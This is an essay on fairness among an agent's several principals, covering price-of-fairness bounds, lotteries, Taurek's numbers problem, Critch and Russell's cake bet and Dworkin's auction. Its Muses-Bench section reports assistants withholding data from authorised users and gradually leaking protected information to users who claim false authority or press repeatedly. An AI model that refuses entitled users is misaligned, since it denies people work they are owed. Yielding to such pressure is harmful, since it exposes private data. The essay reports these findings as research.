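A constraint can also come from outside the agent. A firm might require its staff to give every client four hours, and an employee who complies might privately wish she could spend the time on Ana. The shadow price measures what the firm loses by having the rule, and it would be the same whether she resented the rule or had proposed it herself.

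A binding constraint alone is poor evidence of unequal concern. It shows that something besides the unweighted total affects the allocation. An impartial agent can accept such a limit, and she may have no right to ignore it if her principals jointly own the resource or she has promised them certain shares.

### The price of fairness

A designer who is considering a constraint will want to know how much good it would cost. Bertsimas and colleagues define the price of fairness as the proportion of the highest possible total that is lost by choosing a fair allocation instead:

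price of fairness = (highest total − total under the fair rule) / highest total

For Ana and Ben, requiring equal shares reduces the total benefit by about 5 per cent, and requiring equal results reduces it by 20 per cent. The four-hour floor reduces it by only 2.4 per cent.

Bertsimas and colleagues wanted to know how high the price could go when we know almost nothing about the principals except how many there are. They studied two rules. One is proportional fairness, which in their setting maximises the Nash product. The other is a form of maximin. They assumed that the set of possible benefits is convex, meaning that if two results are possible, every result on the straight line between them is possible too. They also assumed at first that each principal would gain the same maximum if the agent served only that principal. With n principals, the price is then at most:

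- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for the Nash product
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin

| Number of principals | Limit for the Nash product | Limit for maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025), a submitted manuscript, lowers the Nash limit for two principals slightly, to 6.7 per cent, and gives a case that reaches this figure exactly.

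A simple case shows the largest share of the total gain that maximin can lose with two principals. Suppose Fay and Gus share ten hours and can each gain at most 1 unit. Both gain steadily, but Fay reaches her maximum after five hours, while Gus needs all ten. Giving them five hours each produces the highest total, 1.5 units. Maximin gives Fay three hours and twenty minutes and Gus the rest, so each gains two-thirds of a unit. The total falls to 1.33 units, a loss of one-ninth.

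The price of fairness can rise with the number of principals because serving one may use resources that several others need. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of a communications network with links in a row. Suppose there are three links, each able to carry one unit of traffic. Three clients need one link each, and two clients need all three. To carry the most traffic, the administrator serves only the three clients with short routes, for a total of 3 units. Maximin gives each of the five clients a third of a unit, for a total of 1.67, so the price of fairness is 44.4 per cent. The loss arises because each unit carried for a client with a long route displaces three units for clients with short routes.

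Both assumptions matter. The court case isn't convex, because the agent can't make half of each journey. Telephoning lowers the total by 20 per cent from its maximum, but if telephoning did each principal only 0.1 units of good, a floor that required it would lower the total by 98 per cent. Bertsimas and colleagues use a similar set of three options to show that the loss can come as close as we like to 100 per cent with only two principals.

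Ana's maximum is twice Ben's, so the assumption of equal maximums does not hold. In such a case, the original article's more general formulas limit the loss to 38 per cent for the Nash product and 33 per cent for maximin. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* lowers both limits to 25 per cent. The limit for two principals approaches 50 per cent as one's maximum becomes very small relative to the other's.

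Even these figures don't apply to the 20 per cent of their combined total that Ana and Ben lose under equal results, because the two papers use a different kind of maximin. It compares principals by the fraction of their own maximum that each one reaches. With five hours each, Ana and Ben both reach 71 per cent of what ten hours would give them, so this rule gives them equal hours and lowers their combined total by 5 per cent.

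A maximin agent who equalises the benefits themselves can lose nearly all of the highest possible total. If Ana's formula were 10√x, equal results would reduce the total by 80 per cent from its maximum, and the loss would approach 100 per cent as her advantage grew. Equal hours would reduce it by 23 per cent in the same case, and never by more than about 29 per cent, however large her advantage. A designer who expects principals to differ greatly in how much they gain therefore risks a much smaller loss with equal hours than with equal results.

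The calculation needs the common unit that was hard to find, because halving Ben's unit would make equal shares seem to lose nothing. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* accepts rescaling everyone to the same maximum when the figures only represent preferences, but not when they measure something comparable, such as money, minutes of delay or years of healthy life gained from a kidney transplant. In 2021, according to the manuscript, 43,617 patients joined the waiting list for a kidney and only 25,490 transplants took place. Rescaling every patient's gain to 1 would hide that some patients would gain many more years than others.

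The word "price" also implies that the sum is the standard. By her own standard, an agent who maximises the Nash product loses nothing by giving Ana and Ben five hours each, and would do worse by moving three hours to Ana. A utilitarian and a prioritarian can agree that equal shares reduce the total by 5 per cent but disagree about whether that is a reason against equal shares.

### An assistant with fixed priorities

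An agent can combine weights with constraints, as Yang and colleagues do in Muses-Bench, their set of tests for AI assistants with several users. The assistant maximises the weighted sum only over the actions that an explicit policy allows. The policy may forbid the assistant to satisfy a junior user's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone senior, or to reveal private information without permission. These are hard constraints, so the assistant may not break them however much other users would benefit.

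The benchmark contains three special cases:

- **Ranked authority.** Two to ten users give instructions, some of which conflict. A chief executive might tell the assistant to halt development of a product while an engineer asks it to continue. The higher-ranking user prevails, however many lower-ranking users disagree. One set of 304 scenarios tests which instructions the assistant accepts, and another of 1,298 tests whether it carries out the right ones.
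- **Access lists.** The assistant guards a resource such as a salary database and has a list of the people who may see it. In 216 scenarios, it must answer those people and refuse everyone else, including users who claim false authority or put pressure on it.
- **Equal weights with required attendees.** The assistant arranges a meeting. Everyone's preferences have equal weight, but the time must suit every person whose attendance is required. In half of the 216 scenarios the users state their availability at the start, and in the other half the assistant has to ask.

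Scores varied widely across the 26 models. Another model played the users in the second and third cases.

| Task | Lowest score out of 100 | Highest score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right instructions | 14.8 (Llama-3-8B) | 97.3 (Gemini-3-Pro) |
| Carrying them out | 29.8 (Llama-3-8B) | 93.4 (Gemini-3-Pro) |
| Keeping information from unauthorised users | 77.3 (Claude-Sonnet-4.5) | 100 (GPT-5.2) |
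| Giving it to authorised users | 54.9 (GPT-5-Nano) | 97.5 (Claude-Sonnet-4.5) |
| Arranging a valid meeting | 22.9 (Llama-3-70B) | 80.1 (GLM-5.3) |

The access scores show that an assistant can obey a constraint and still serve a principal badly. GPT-5.2 never gave protected information to the wrong person, but it gave authorised users what they asked for only 61 per cent of the time. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 had the best record with authorised users and the worst with unauthorised ones. The policy did not require this trade-off, since an assistant that checked the list correctly could have scored 100 for both privacy and service. GLM-5.3 came closer than either model, with scores of 98.1 and 92.9 respectively.

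Several models also became less reliable as conversations went on. Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score, for example, fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. If repeated requests can get an assistant to break a constraint, it isn't a hard constraint in practice, even if it is written as one in the assistant's instructions.

Meetings were the hardest task, and an extra experiment with four models helps to explain why. When a single organiser spoke for everybody, with the same calendars and requirements, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in keeping track of separate people rather than in finding a time that met the constraints. The exact scores depend partly on the model that simulates the users. When a weaker model did so, success at arranging meetings fell by 3 to 28 points.

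None of these scores measures equal concern. Yang and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of compliance with explicit policies. In the first case, the executive's instruction prevails because of her rank, even if the engineer has far more at stake. In the third, the assistant gives the attendees equal weight because the researchers told it to. An assistant could get a perfect score without caring about any of the users, or care equally about all of them and still fail because it confused their calendars. In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) even raised scores on the first two tasks without retraining the models, by using separate software to enforce permissions and priorities.

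One experiment suggests that a model may apply priorities it wasn't given. Yang and colleagues told four models that authority depended on responsibility for the task, not job title, and gave the most authority to the users with the most junior titles. Three of the models did about as well as before, but Claude-Sonnet-4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which the researchers attribute partly to an assumption that senior people take precedence. That assumption is about whose instructions to follow, and a model could make it without giving more weight to senior people's interests.

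## Equal chances and equal turns

A floor guarantees every principal something, which an agent with one kidney and two patients cannot do. One patient will go without, whatever weights she uses. Many people think she should choose between them at random.

### Diamond's coin and Machina's mother

In 1967 Peter Diamond used a case like this against Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities. A government has one indivisible unit of a good to give to one of two people who are alike in every relevant way. It can give the good to the first person or toss a fair coin. Diamond preferred the coin because it gives the second person a "fair shake". In *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, Segal describes the case with a kidney as the good, worth 1 to whoever gets it.

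| Policy | Expected benefit to person 1 | Expected benefit to person 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to person 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Give it to person 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The sum is the same in every row, so an agent who maximises it has no reason to toss a coin. Neither does an agent who applies maximin to the results, since the worse-off person ends up with 0 whoever wins. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, trace the difficulty to a principle they call State Dominance, which implies that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however chance turns out. Anyone who thinks tossing the coin is better has to reject that principle or find some difference between the outcomes.

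Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave a family version of the case. A mother has one treat and two children, and doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give the treat directly to either child. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* treats the mother and Diamond's government as the same example, one that violates the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem.

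A mother who gives the treat to her daughter without flipping a coin can pass the symmetry test if she would have been equally willing to give it to her son, so her concern for them may still be equal. Flipping a coin would give the son a chance at the treat, and the dispute is about whether that chance is worth anything once he has lost.

An agent who thinks it is can apply her welfare function to expected benefits instead of results. The Nash product then favours the coin, since ½ × ½ is more than 1 × 0. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, work out what else such an agent is committed to. They keep most of Harsanyi's conditions but require her to prefer an even lottery between two equally good options whenever some people favour one option and some the other. They also require that if two options are equally good, a lottery giving them chances of one third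 and two thirds is as good as one with the chances reversed. The agent's welfare function must then be quadratic. For two principals whom she treats alike, one such function is

A(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are their expected benefits and A is at least 0 but less than 1. If A were 1, this would be the square of the sum and would rank options as the sum does. With A at ½, giving the kidney away outright scores ½ and tossing a coin scores ¾.

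### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, still maintained that policymakers are bound by the ordinary rules of rational choice under risk. The mother's case shows what may happen to someone who breaks them. Suppose the coin favours her daughter. Her son points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, as she is about to do. By her own preferences she ought to toss again, and the same would be true after every toss, so neither child would ever get the treat.

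Machina's mother answers that the boy has had his chance. Epstein and Segal think this is a good answer, but it requires her to let a past event affect how she ranks her present options. They give an example with two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. A planner who maximises the product of expected benefits will toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected benefit of 7.

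Now suppose person 1 wins the toss. If the planner ranked the remaining options by the product u₁u₂ again, she would break her plan and give the loser all the money, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. To keep to the plan, she has to rank them by u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂ instead. This formula favours the winner because he would have done much worse if he had lost the toss. The planner's weights are now unequal, even though the toss gave her no reason to care more about person 1 than she did before.

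Parents can avoid some of this by getting agreement first. *Buy-in Before Randomization* (jefftk, 2022) describes two children who both want their hair washed second. They think a coin toss is fair until one of them loses, and then the loser points out that they had to go first last time or that their hair is longer. So jefftk won't toss the coin until both have promised to accept the result.

In another reply, Harsanyi asked in 1975 why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If an army needs one of two men and drafts the one with green eyes, the selection is already a matter of chance, since nobody picks the colour of his eyes. This reply applies even if nobody asks for a second toss. Epstein and Segal partly agree. They allow that if the rule about green eyes was in place before anyone was born, birth may already have served as the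 toss, and another might gain nothing.

They also use this kind of example against utilitarians. Suppose surgeons could exchange people's organs without cost or risk. When someone's kidney failed, the state could do nothing, or it could pick a citizen at random and force her to swap kidneys with the patient. A utilitarian would be indifferent between these policies, because one person has a bad kidney either way. Most of us would object to the forced swap. Epstein and Segal can explain why, since on their view life's lottery has already taken place and the citizen no longer has to give the patient another chance.

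An agent could choose a rule about eye colour after looking at her principals' eyes, a weakness that a coin doesn't have. A judge made a similar point in the case of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that those aboard should have drawn lots, partly because no other method would guard against partiality. Utilitarians can accept this reason for a lottery, but it doesn't apply when everyone knows the agent is impartial, and Diamond's intuition was supposed to hold in that case too.

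Harsanyi's defenders can also try to fit the intuition into his theory. Broome suggested that we describe the outcomes more fully, so that losing a fair toss and being passed over without one count as different outcomes. If being passed over is worse for the loser by 0.1, then giving the kidney to one patient without a toss produces a total of 0.9, while tossing the coin produces 1. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but doubt that it settles the matter, because we still have to say how to redescribe the outcomes and show that the new descriptions are consistent. They explore a related idea, that a chance may itself be good for the person who has it. If a 50% chance of the kidney is worth 0.55 to each patient, tossing the coin produces 1.1.

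Both moves save the sum by adding something to the list of benefits, but if we may add whatever gives the verdict we want, we can no longer use the sum to decide what to do. It also seems odd to tell a dying patient that the chance he lost did him some good. When the stakes are equal, however, an agent hardly needs to resolve this. A coin toss takes almost no effort and protects her principals from favouritism, so a utilitarian can recommend it too. The disagreement matters when a lottery would lead to more deaths.

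### One person or five

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagined having a drug that six people need to survive. One needs all of it, while the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin. That would give all six the same chance of living, and he thought it the best way to express equal concern and respect for each person.

Taurek denied that everybody has to regard five deaths as worse than one. Each of the five, like the sixth person, stands to lose only his own life. Taurek also thought that the sixth person, if he owned the drug, would do nothing wrong by taking it himself. That would be puzzling if the death of the five were a worse outcome that anyone would have to prevent.

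Frances Kamm, in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), argued for saving the larger number without adding one person's loss to another's. Suppose we can save either A or both B and C. It is worse if B and C die than if only B dies. A's death is just as bad as B's. So it is worse if B and C die than if A dies. Taurek could reply that A's death and B's are not equally bad, even though neither is worse than the other. A career in law may likewise be neither better nor worse than one in music, without the two being equally good. If the deaths are related in this way, the deaths of B and C need not be worse than A's, even though they are worse than B's alone.

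T. M. Scanlon's version, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), rests on the complaint C could make. An agent who can save only A or B might reasonably toss a coin. If she still tosses a coin when saving B would also save C, then C can object that she hasn't counted his life, since it made no difference to what she did. Scanlon concludes that C should break the tie. Kamm reached a similar view by balancing A's claim against B's and using C's to break the tie, but she makes an exception for trivial claims. If C had only a sore throat, saving B in order to cure it too would take away A's half chance of living for the sake of something trivial. An agent who maximises the sum of benefits would have to save B even then.

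Jens Timmermann (2004) proposed a weighted lottery in which the agent draws one person's name at random, saves that person, and then saves anyone else the agent still can. When C joins B, the chance that the agent saves their side rises from one half to two thirds, so C can't say he made no difference. The three methods compare as follows for Taurek's six people.

| Method | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Expected survivors |
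|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Draw a name | 17% | 83% | 4.33 |
| Save the five | 0% | 100% | 5 |

When the groups are very unequal, drawing a name loses far fewer lives on average than tossing a coin. With n people on one side and one on the other, drawing a name saves an average of (n − 1)/(n + 1) fewer lives than always saving the larger group, a loss of less than one life however large n is. Tossing a coin loses an average of (n − 1)/2, or nearly 500 lives if n is a thousand. But the low average is little comfort if the lone person's name is drawn and a thousand people die. Scanlon saw no point in holding any lottery once there was a good reason to save the larger group. Like Harsanyi, he thought it enough that luck had already determined which group each person was in.

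I don't think Timmermann's method is an answer to someone who thinks numbers matter for their own sake, but it does remove Scanlon's objection, which was only that C had been ignored.

Taurek allowed an exception that covers many agents with several principals. If the six had pooled their money to buy the drug before any of them knew who would need how much, each could have agreed to a rule of saving the larger number, because it would give him five chances in six of surviving, against one in two with a coin toss. An agent who follows that rule on their behalf treats them as equals, even though the person who needs the whole supply gets nothing. The argument is weaker if that person was born with the condition that makes him need so much. Like Ben, who never had a chance of being Ana, he could say that the rule never improved his chances.

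### Claims and their strength

Broome gave the most developed account of why lotteries are fair in his article *Fairness* (1990). He distinguishes claims, which are reasons owed to the person herself, from other reasons for giving someone a good. In his example, somebody must go on a mission that will probably kill her, and one candidate has special talents for it. Her talents are a reason to send her, but they don't weaken her claim to stay alive, which is as strong as anyone's. Sending her because she is the best candidate may be right overall but still unfair to her.

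On Broome's theory, fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. Two people with equal claims to a cake should get half each. A kidney can't be divided, so two patients with equal claims to one can get equal shares only if neither gets it. That would be perfectly fair, because fairness in Broome's sense depends only on how people fare compared with one another, but it would waste the kidney. A lottery is the next best option. A chance of getting the kidney is worth much less than the kidney, but it partly satisfies a claim, and the agent can give both patients an equal chance.

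When claims are unequal, the same reasoning favours unequal chances. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies this to AI systems that serve people with conflicting values and claims of different strengths, and concludes that such systems need some randomness. It cites their scale, their shared data, and the tendency of many organisations to rely on the same algorithm. A job applicant whose score is always slightly below the best loses one job if only one employer uses the scoring program, but she may never work if they all do.

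Proportional chances are harder to accept when one person has much more at stake than the other. Suppose that in Dworkin's case of the two sick children, the dying child's claim is 99 times as strong as the other child's, and the parent holds a weighted lottery. One time in a hundred, the parent still has to let her die to make the other child comfortable. Broome can reply that fairness is not the only thing that matters and that being fair here would do too much harm, but his theory gives us no way to decide how much harm is too much.

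An agent can use Epstein and Segal's formula to decide whether to hold a lottery and at what odds. Suppose a kidney would do one patient a units of good and the other b units, where a is larger, and whoever misses out gets nothing. An agent who maximises the formula will give the kidney outright to the patient who gains more if a/b is at least 1/A, and will hold a lottery otherwise. If A is ½, that patient gets the kidney outright when she would gain at least twice as much as the other. If she would gain one and a half times as much, she gets a 73 per cent chance, and if their gains are equal, each gets 50 per cent.

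When A is 0, there is no dividing line, and the formula is twice the product of the expected benefits. If the first patient's chance is p, that product is pa × (1 − p)b, which is greatest when p is one half, whatever a and b are. So an agent who adopts the product because it handles Diamond's case well would toss a coin for the drug in Dworkin's case. She needs a rule that values giving each patient a chance but also considers how much each would benefit.

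### Taking turns

An agent who repeatedly allocates the same kind of good can use turns instead of relying on chance. If Machina's mother has a treat today and another tomorrow, she can give one to each child. Tossing a coin each day would leave one child with both treats half the time. Over ten days, tossing would give the children five treats each only about a quarter of the time, and about one time in nine one child would get eight or more. Taking turns and tossing a coin give both children the same expected number of treats, so a parent who prefers turns must care about results as well as chances. She might still toss a coin to decide who goes first.

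Taking turns gives up equality in each round for equality over the whole period, and this can also make sense for divisible goods. Suppose Ana and Ben's agent has ten hours this week and ten next week. This week, as usual, a given number of hours does Ana twice as much good as Ben, but next week they swap formulas. If the agent gives them five hours each in both weeks, each gets 6.71 units over the two weeks. If she gives Ana eight hours this week and Ben eight next week, each still has ten hours in total but gets 7.07 units.

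Needs rarely alternate so neatly. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) studies how to divide something when nobody knows in advance what it will be worth to each person. It models a single decision, but notes that the model can also represent a decision made many times, which justifies aiming for fairness in expectation. Suppose the agent gives away one ticket each week, worth 10 units to one principal and 2 to the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who wants it more. If they take strict turns, each gets an average of 3 units a week, but if the ticket always goes to whoever wants it more, each gets an average of 5.

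After a year of this, Ana will probably have had between 22 and 30 of the 52 tickets. After four weeks, there is a one-in-eight chance that the same person has had all four. An agent can therefore tolerate more inequality in a given week if she expects to serve both principals for longer.

Suppose Ben may leave after the first week of the fortnight. If he does, he will have received two hours and 1.41 units, instead of the five hours and 2.24 units he would have received under equal shares. He gives up 0.82 units in the first week to gain 1.18 in the second, so the plan raises his expected total only if he is at least 69 per cent likely to stay. An agent who thinks he is less likely than that to stay should keep the hours closer to equal from the start, because she can't take back the time she has spent on Ana.

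When a new principal arrives, the agent has to decide when to start counting the hours she gives each one. Suppose Ana and Ben have each had five hours a week for a year when Carla joins them. If the agent wants to equalise everyone's hours since the beginning, she must give Carla all ten hours a week for the next six months. If she counts from Carla's arrival, each of them gets three hours and twenty minutes a week. Counting from the beginning is hard to justify, because the agent had no duty to serve Carla before and so hasn't deprived her of anything. Going without help for so long may have left Carla badly off, but a prioritarian would then favour her because she is badly off, and would do the same if the cause were bad luck.

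Some writers doubt that what one person received in the past can ever be a reason to give something to another. In *Outcomes, Reasons, and Equality*, Peters (2000) returns to the parent who regrets giving a daughter dessert, and supposes that neither the daughter nor her brother could find out what the other had. Peters suspects many people would still feel some reason to give the brother dessert too, but thinks only the consequences of equal treatment could justify doing so.

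Taking turns doesn't depend on the reason that Peters rejects. In his example, dessert is bad for both children, and the son would get it only because his sister did. In Machina's example, the mother has a treat that would be good for either child. If her daughter had yesterday's treat, that matters because, on Broome's theory, the mother needs to know how far she has already satisfied each child's claim.

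### A bet about a cake

When principals disagree about the odds, even an agent that begins with equal weights may end up favouring one of them. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

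If the robot cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. They could instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this to sharing.

A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. Suppose the weights add up to 1. If Alice's weight is below one third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake. If it is between one third and two thirds, the robot cuts the cake in half, and if it is above two thirds, the robot gives Alice the whole cake. The colour can affect the choice only when Alice's weight is exactly one third or two thirds, because the robot is then indifferent between two of these actions and could use the colour to choose. Even then, one principal expects no more than 20.

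Critch and Russell prove that the weights must change. Before the robot has seen anything, each policy has an expected benefit for Alice, calculated from her beliefs, and one for Bob, calculated from his. The robot can also choose between policies at random, so it can achieve any weighted average of the available pairs of expected benefits. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises a weighted sum of the two expected benefits for some weights w₁ and w₂.

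Alice's expected benefit is itself a sum. For each thing that the robot might observe, we multiply the probability she gives it by the benefit she would then expect, and add up the results. The robot can choose a separate action for each observation, so after observing o it should choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁ + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂

P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to the observation, and E₁ and E₂ are the benefits they would expect from the action once they knew the observation. In effect, the robot multiplies each principal's weight by how well that principal's beliefs predicted events. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, both weights would be multiplied by the same number and their ratio would never change, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

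Suppose the weights start at one half each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. With the weights rescaled to add up to 1, giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, cutting it in half scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. If Alice also won a second disagreement of the same strength, the ratio would be 81 to 1, and if Bob won it, the weights would be equal again.

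Milder disagreements may not change how the robot divides the cake. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 per cent sure, the ratio after a red cake would be 3 to 2, and the robot would still cut it in half. Neither would have reason to prefer the bet, which would then be worth only 18 to each.

After seeing a red cake, the robot acts as if it cared nine times as much about Alice as about Bob. But w₁ and w₂ are still one half each, and if the cake had been green, the robot would have favored Bob by the same ratio. Critch and Russell compare the process to settling a bet. Someone holding the stakes for two friends gives all the money to the winner, which doesn't mean she likes him better.

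That comparison explains the robot's behaviour only because Alice and Bob agreed to the policy. Knowing the colour of a cake doesn't affect how much good it would do a principal, so it can't count as part of a principal's situation in the symmetry test. If the robot had adopted the policy on its own, Bob could fairly ask why Alice's lucky guess entitled her to his half. Their agreement is a separate reason for the allocation, as a promise would be.

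An agent who cares about Alice and Bob also has a reason to discourage the bet. Half a cake each is worth 40 to them in total, and a whole cake for one of them is worth 30, so the bet is certain to reduce their total by 10. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, which adds up to 54, more than any division of the cake could produce. If the agent thinks red and green are equally likely, she expects the bet to give each of them only 15.

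Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe this conflict in general terms. An agent can respect her principals' unanimous preferences both ex ante and ex post when everyone accepts the same probabilities, but she may have to favour one standard or find a compromise when their probabilities differ. Critch and Russell judge policies ex ante, by what the principals themselves expect. This is reasonable for an agent that mainly carries out the wishes of two adults who own it jointly, such as the shared office software Critch and Russell mention, but less so for a parent whose children want to bet their supper on the colour of a cake.

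The theorem also requires the principals to know each other's beliefs and still disagree, an assumption Critch and Russell call critical. But if Alice learned how sure Bob was, she might wonder whether he had seen the cake. An agent who cared about both would encourage them to compare their evidence before Alice accepted the bet. If they came to agree on the odds, their expected benefits from the bet would add up to only 30, so at least one of them would rather share.

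Betting a cake does limited harm, but the new weights apply to everything the agent does afterwards. Suppose she next has ten hours to divide between Alice and Bob, and x hours of her help do either of them √x units of good. With weights of 9 to 1, she gives Alice 81 times as much time as Bob, who gets about seven minutes. He needs her help as much as he did before he was wrong about the cake. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract works only if the principals are willing to uphold it after the bets are settled, and Bob may well be unwilling. The agent could have guaranteed from the beginning that each of them would get a few hours. Each was confident of winning and would have thought the guarantee a waste, but it would have protected whichever of them turned out to be wrong.

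## When principals are owed equal shares

Suppose Ana and Ben jointly hire an agent for ten hours at £20 an hour, and each pays £100. If the agent gives Ana eight hours and Ben two because Ana benefits more, Ben can complain that he paid for five. He can accept that the agent cares about them equally and still say that she owes him half her time, whatever she feels about him and however little good it does.

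If Ben is right, the agent isn't free to work out the shares from equal concern. Besides his argument from payment, three others lead to the same conclusion. They rest on Dworkin's later theory of equality, the insult in a smaller share, and the difficulty of checking what an agent really cares about.

### Principals who paid the same

If Ana gets eight hours and Ben gets two, Ben has paid £50 an hour and Ana has paid £12.50. In effect, £60 of his money buys time for her. On his own, he could have hired the agent for five hours with his £100 and got 2.24 units of good instead of 1.41. If agents always maximised the total, people like Ben would be foolish to share one with people like Ana.

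This argument supports equal shares only when the payments are equal. If Ana had paid £160 and Ben £40, it would entitle Ana to eight hours and Ben to two. The argument is a case of Aristotle's proportional equality, with payment as the relevant quality.

Whether Ana and Ben are owed equal shares also depends on what they thought they were buying. People who pay the same premium for fire insurance don't expect the same payout, and someone whose house never burns down has no grounds for complaint. If Ana and Ben had signed up before either knew who would have the 2 in their formula, they might have wanted an agent who maximised the total, because that would have given both better prospects. But if they already knew their situations and said nothing about how to divide the agent's time, their equal payments are good evidence that each expected half.

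Ben has a right to five hours, but he can sell some of them. If he and Ana would each pay £100 for a unit of good, three of his hours are worth £82 to him and £118 to her. She could buy them for £100, and both would gain. Ana would again have eight hours and Ben two, but Ben would have agreed to the division and been paid for it.

Broome calls a right of this kind a claim. The agent can care about Ana and Ben equally and still have to keep her bargain with them. The argument from payment therefore limits what she may do, but it doesn't show that equal concern itself requires equal shares.

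### Dworkin's auction

Dworkin's later work ties equal concern more closely to equal shares. In his 1976 essay, a parent could show equal concern by giving all the medicine to one child. In articles from 1981, which he reprinted in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), he argued that a government treats its citizens with equal concern only if it devotes an equal share of resources to each of their lives. If every agent who distributes resources has the same duty, no agent can give her principals unequal shares and claim equal concern for them.

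Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* (2014), a page of lecture notes by Michael Green, explains Dworkin's envy test, under which shares are equal if nobody would swap their own bundle of goods for anyone else's. Dworkin imagined reaching such a division through an auction among castaways on an island that belongs to nobody. They all receive the same number of clamshells to bid for everything on the island, and the auctioneer adjusts the prices until every item has a buyer and nobody wants to change their bids.

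Suppose an agent has eight free hours in the mornings and four in the evenings. Ana and Carla can use only evenings, and Ben can use only mornings. Each has 100 tokens to bid with. Ana and Carla bid the evening hours up to 50 tokens each, so they get two hours apiece. Nobody bids against Ben, so he gets all eight morning hours. He has four times as much of the agent's time as Ana or Carla, but the shares are equal by Dworkin's measure, because neither of them would swap two evening hours for eight morning hours that she can't use.

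Identical bundles would also pass the envy test, since nobody can prefer a bundle exactly like their own. Each person would get two hours and forty minutes in the mornings and an hour and twenty minutes in the evenings. Ben would have a third of the usable time he gets from the auction, and Ana and Carla two-thirds of theirs. Dworkin therefore wanted an auction as well as the envy test, so that the cost of each person's bundle would depend on how much other people wanted what was in it.

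In the original example, where the hours are all alike, the auction gives Ana and Ben five hours each. If Ana had eight, Ben would want to swap shares. The agent couldn't justify this by saying that Ana benefits more from the hours, because Dworkin measures a share by what other people would give up to have it, regardless of how much it benefits its owner.

This theory doesn't condemn the parent in Dworkin's example for giving the uncomfortable child no medicine, even though the child would like some, because it counts people's health and talents among their resources. The uncomfortable child wouldn't change places with her sister if she had to take the fatal disease along with the dose. To work out what unlucky people should receive, Dworkin asks what insurance they would have bought if everyone had faced the same risks. Children who didn't know which disease they would catch would surely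 want the dose to go to whichever of them was dying.

Insurance may not help Ben, however. If the 2 in Ana's formula comes from a talent of hers, Ben has had bad luck that he might have insured against. But, as in Harsanyi's argument for the sum, someone who wanted the highest expected benefit would choose a policy that gave her eight hours if she turned out like Ana and only two if she turned out like Ben. The economist John Roemer raised this kind of objection to Dworkin in 1985. More cautious people would choose different policies. Once talents count as resources, the theory no longer clearly favours equal hours.

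Green adds in his notes that someone with a serious disability might receive a generous payout and still envy people who can work. One of his colleagues showed that an auction can have more than one result that passes the envy test.

The auction starts by giving everyone the same number of tokens. That is reasonable for castaways on an unowned island, and perhaps for citizens whose government makes the laws of property. It is less obviously right for Singer's rescuer, because one victim is much more badly injured than the other and neither has a prior claim to half her morphine. An agent can use the auction to work out what equal shares would be, but she first has to know that her principals have equal claims to what she is dividing.

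### A smaller share as a slight

Ben might care less about the hours than about what the agent seems to think of him. She spent two hours on his affairs and eight on Ana's, and he takes this to mean that she thinks Ana matters more. A defender of equal shares can say that the agent doesn't decide what her conduct expresses. A guest who shakes hands with everyone at a party except one person insults that person, whatever the guest privately feels.

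The argument is most convincing for goods that people value mainly as recognition, such as a vote or a turn to speak. Giving well-informed citizens two votes might lead to better laws, but it would publicly rank everyone else below them.

Principals are seldom owed equal shares of an agent's hours in the way that voters are owed equal votes. Whether Ben can reasonably feel slighted depends on why he got fewer hours, and he can ask the agent. Equal shares can be insulting too. The earthquake victim with the crushed leg might resent a rescuer who gave her one shot of morphine because the person with a gashed thigh was getting one. The hardest cases are those where the agent can't give her reason, for instance because Ana is ill and has asked her to keep it secret. Ben may then reasonably feel slighted while being wrong about why he got fewer hours.

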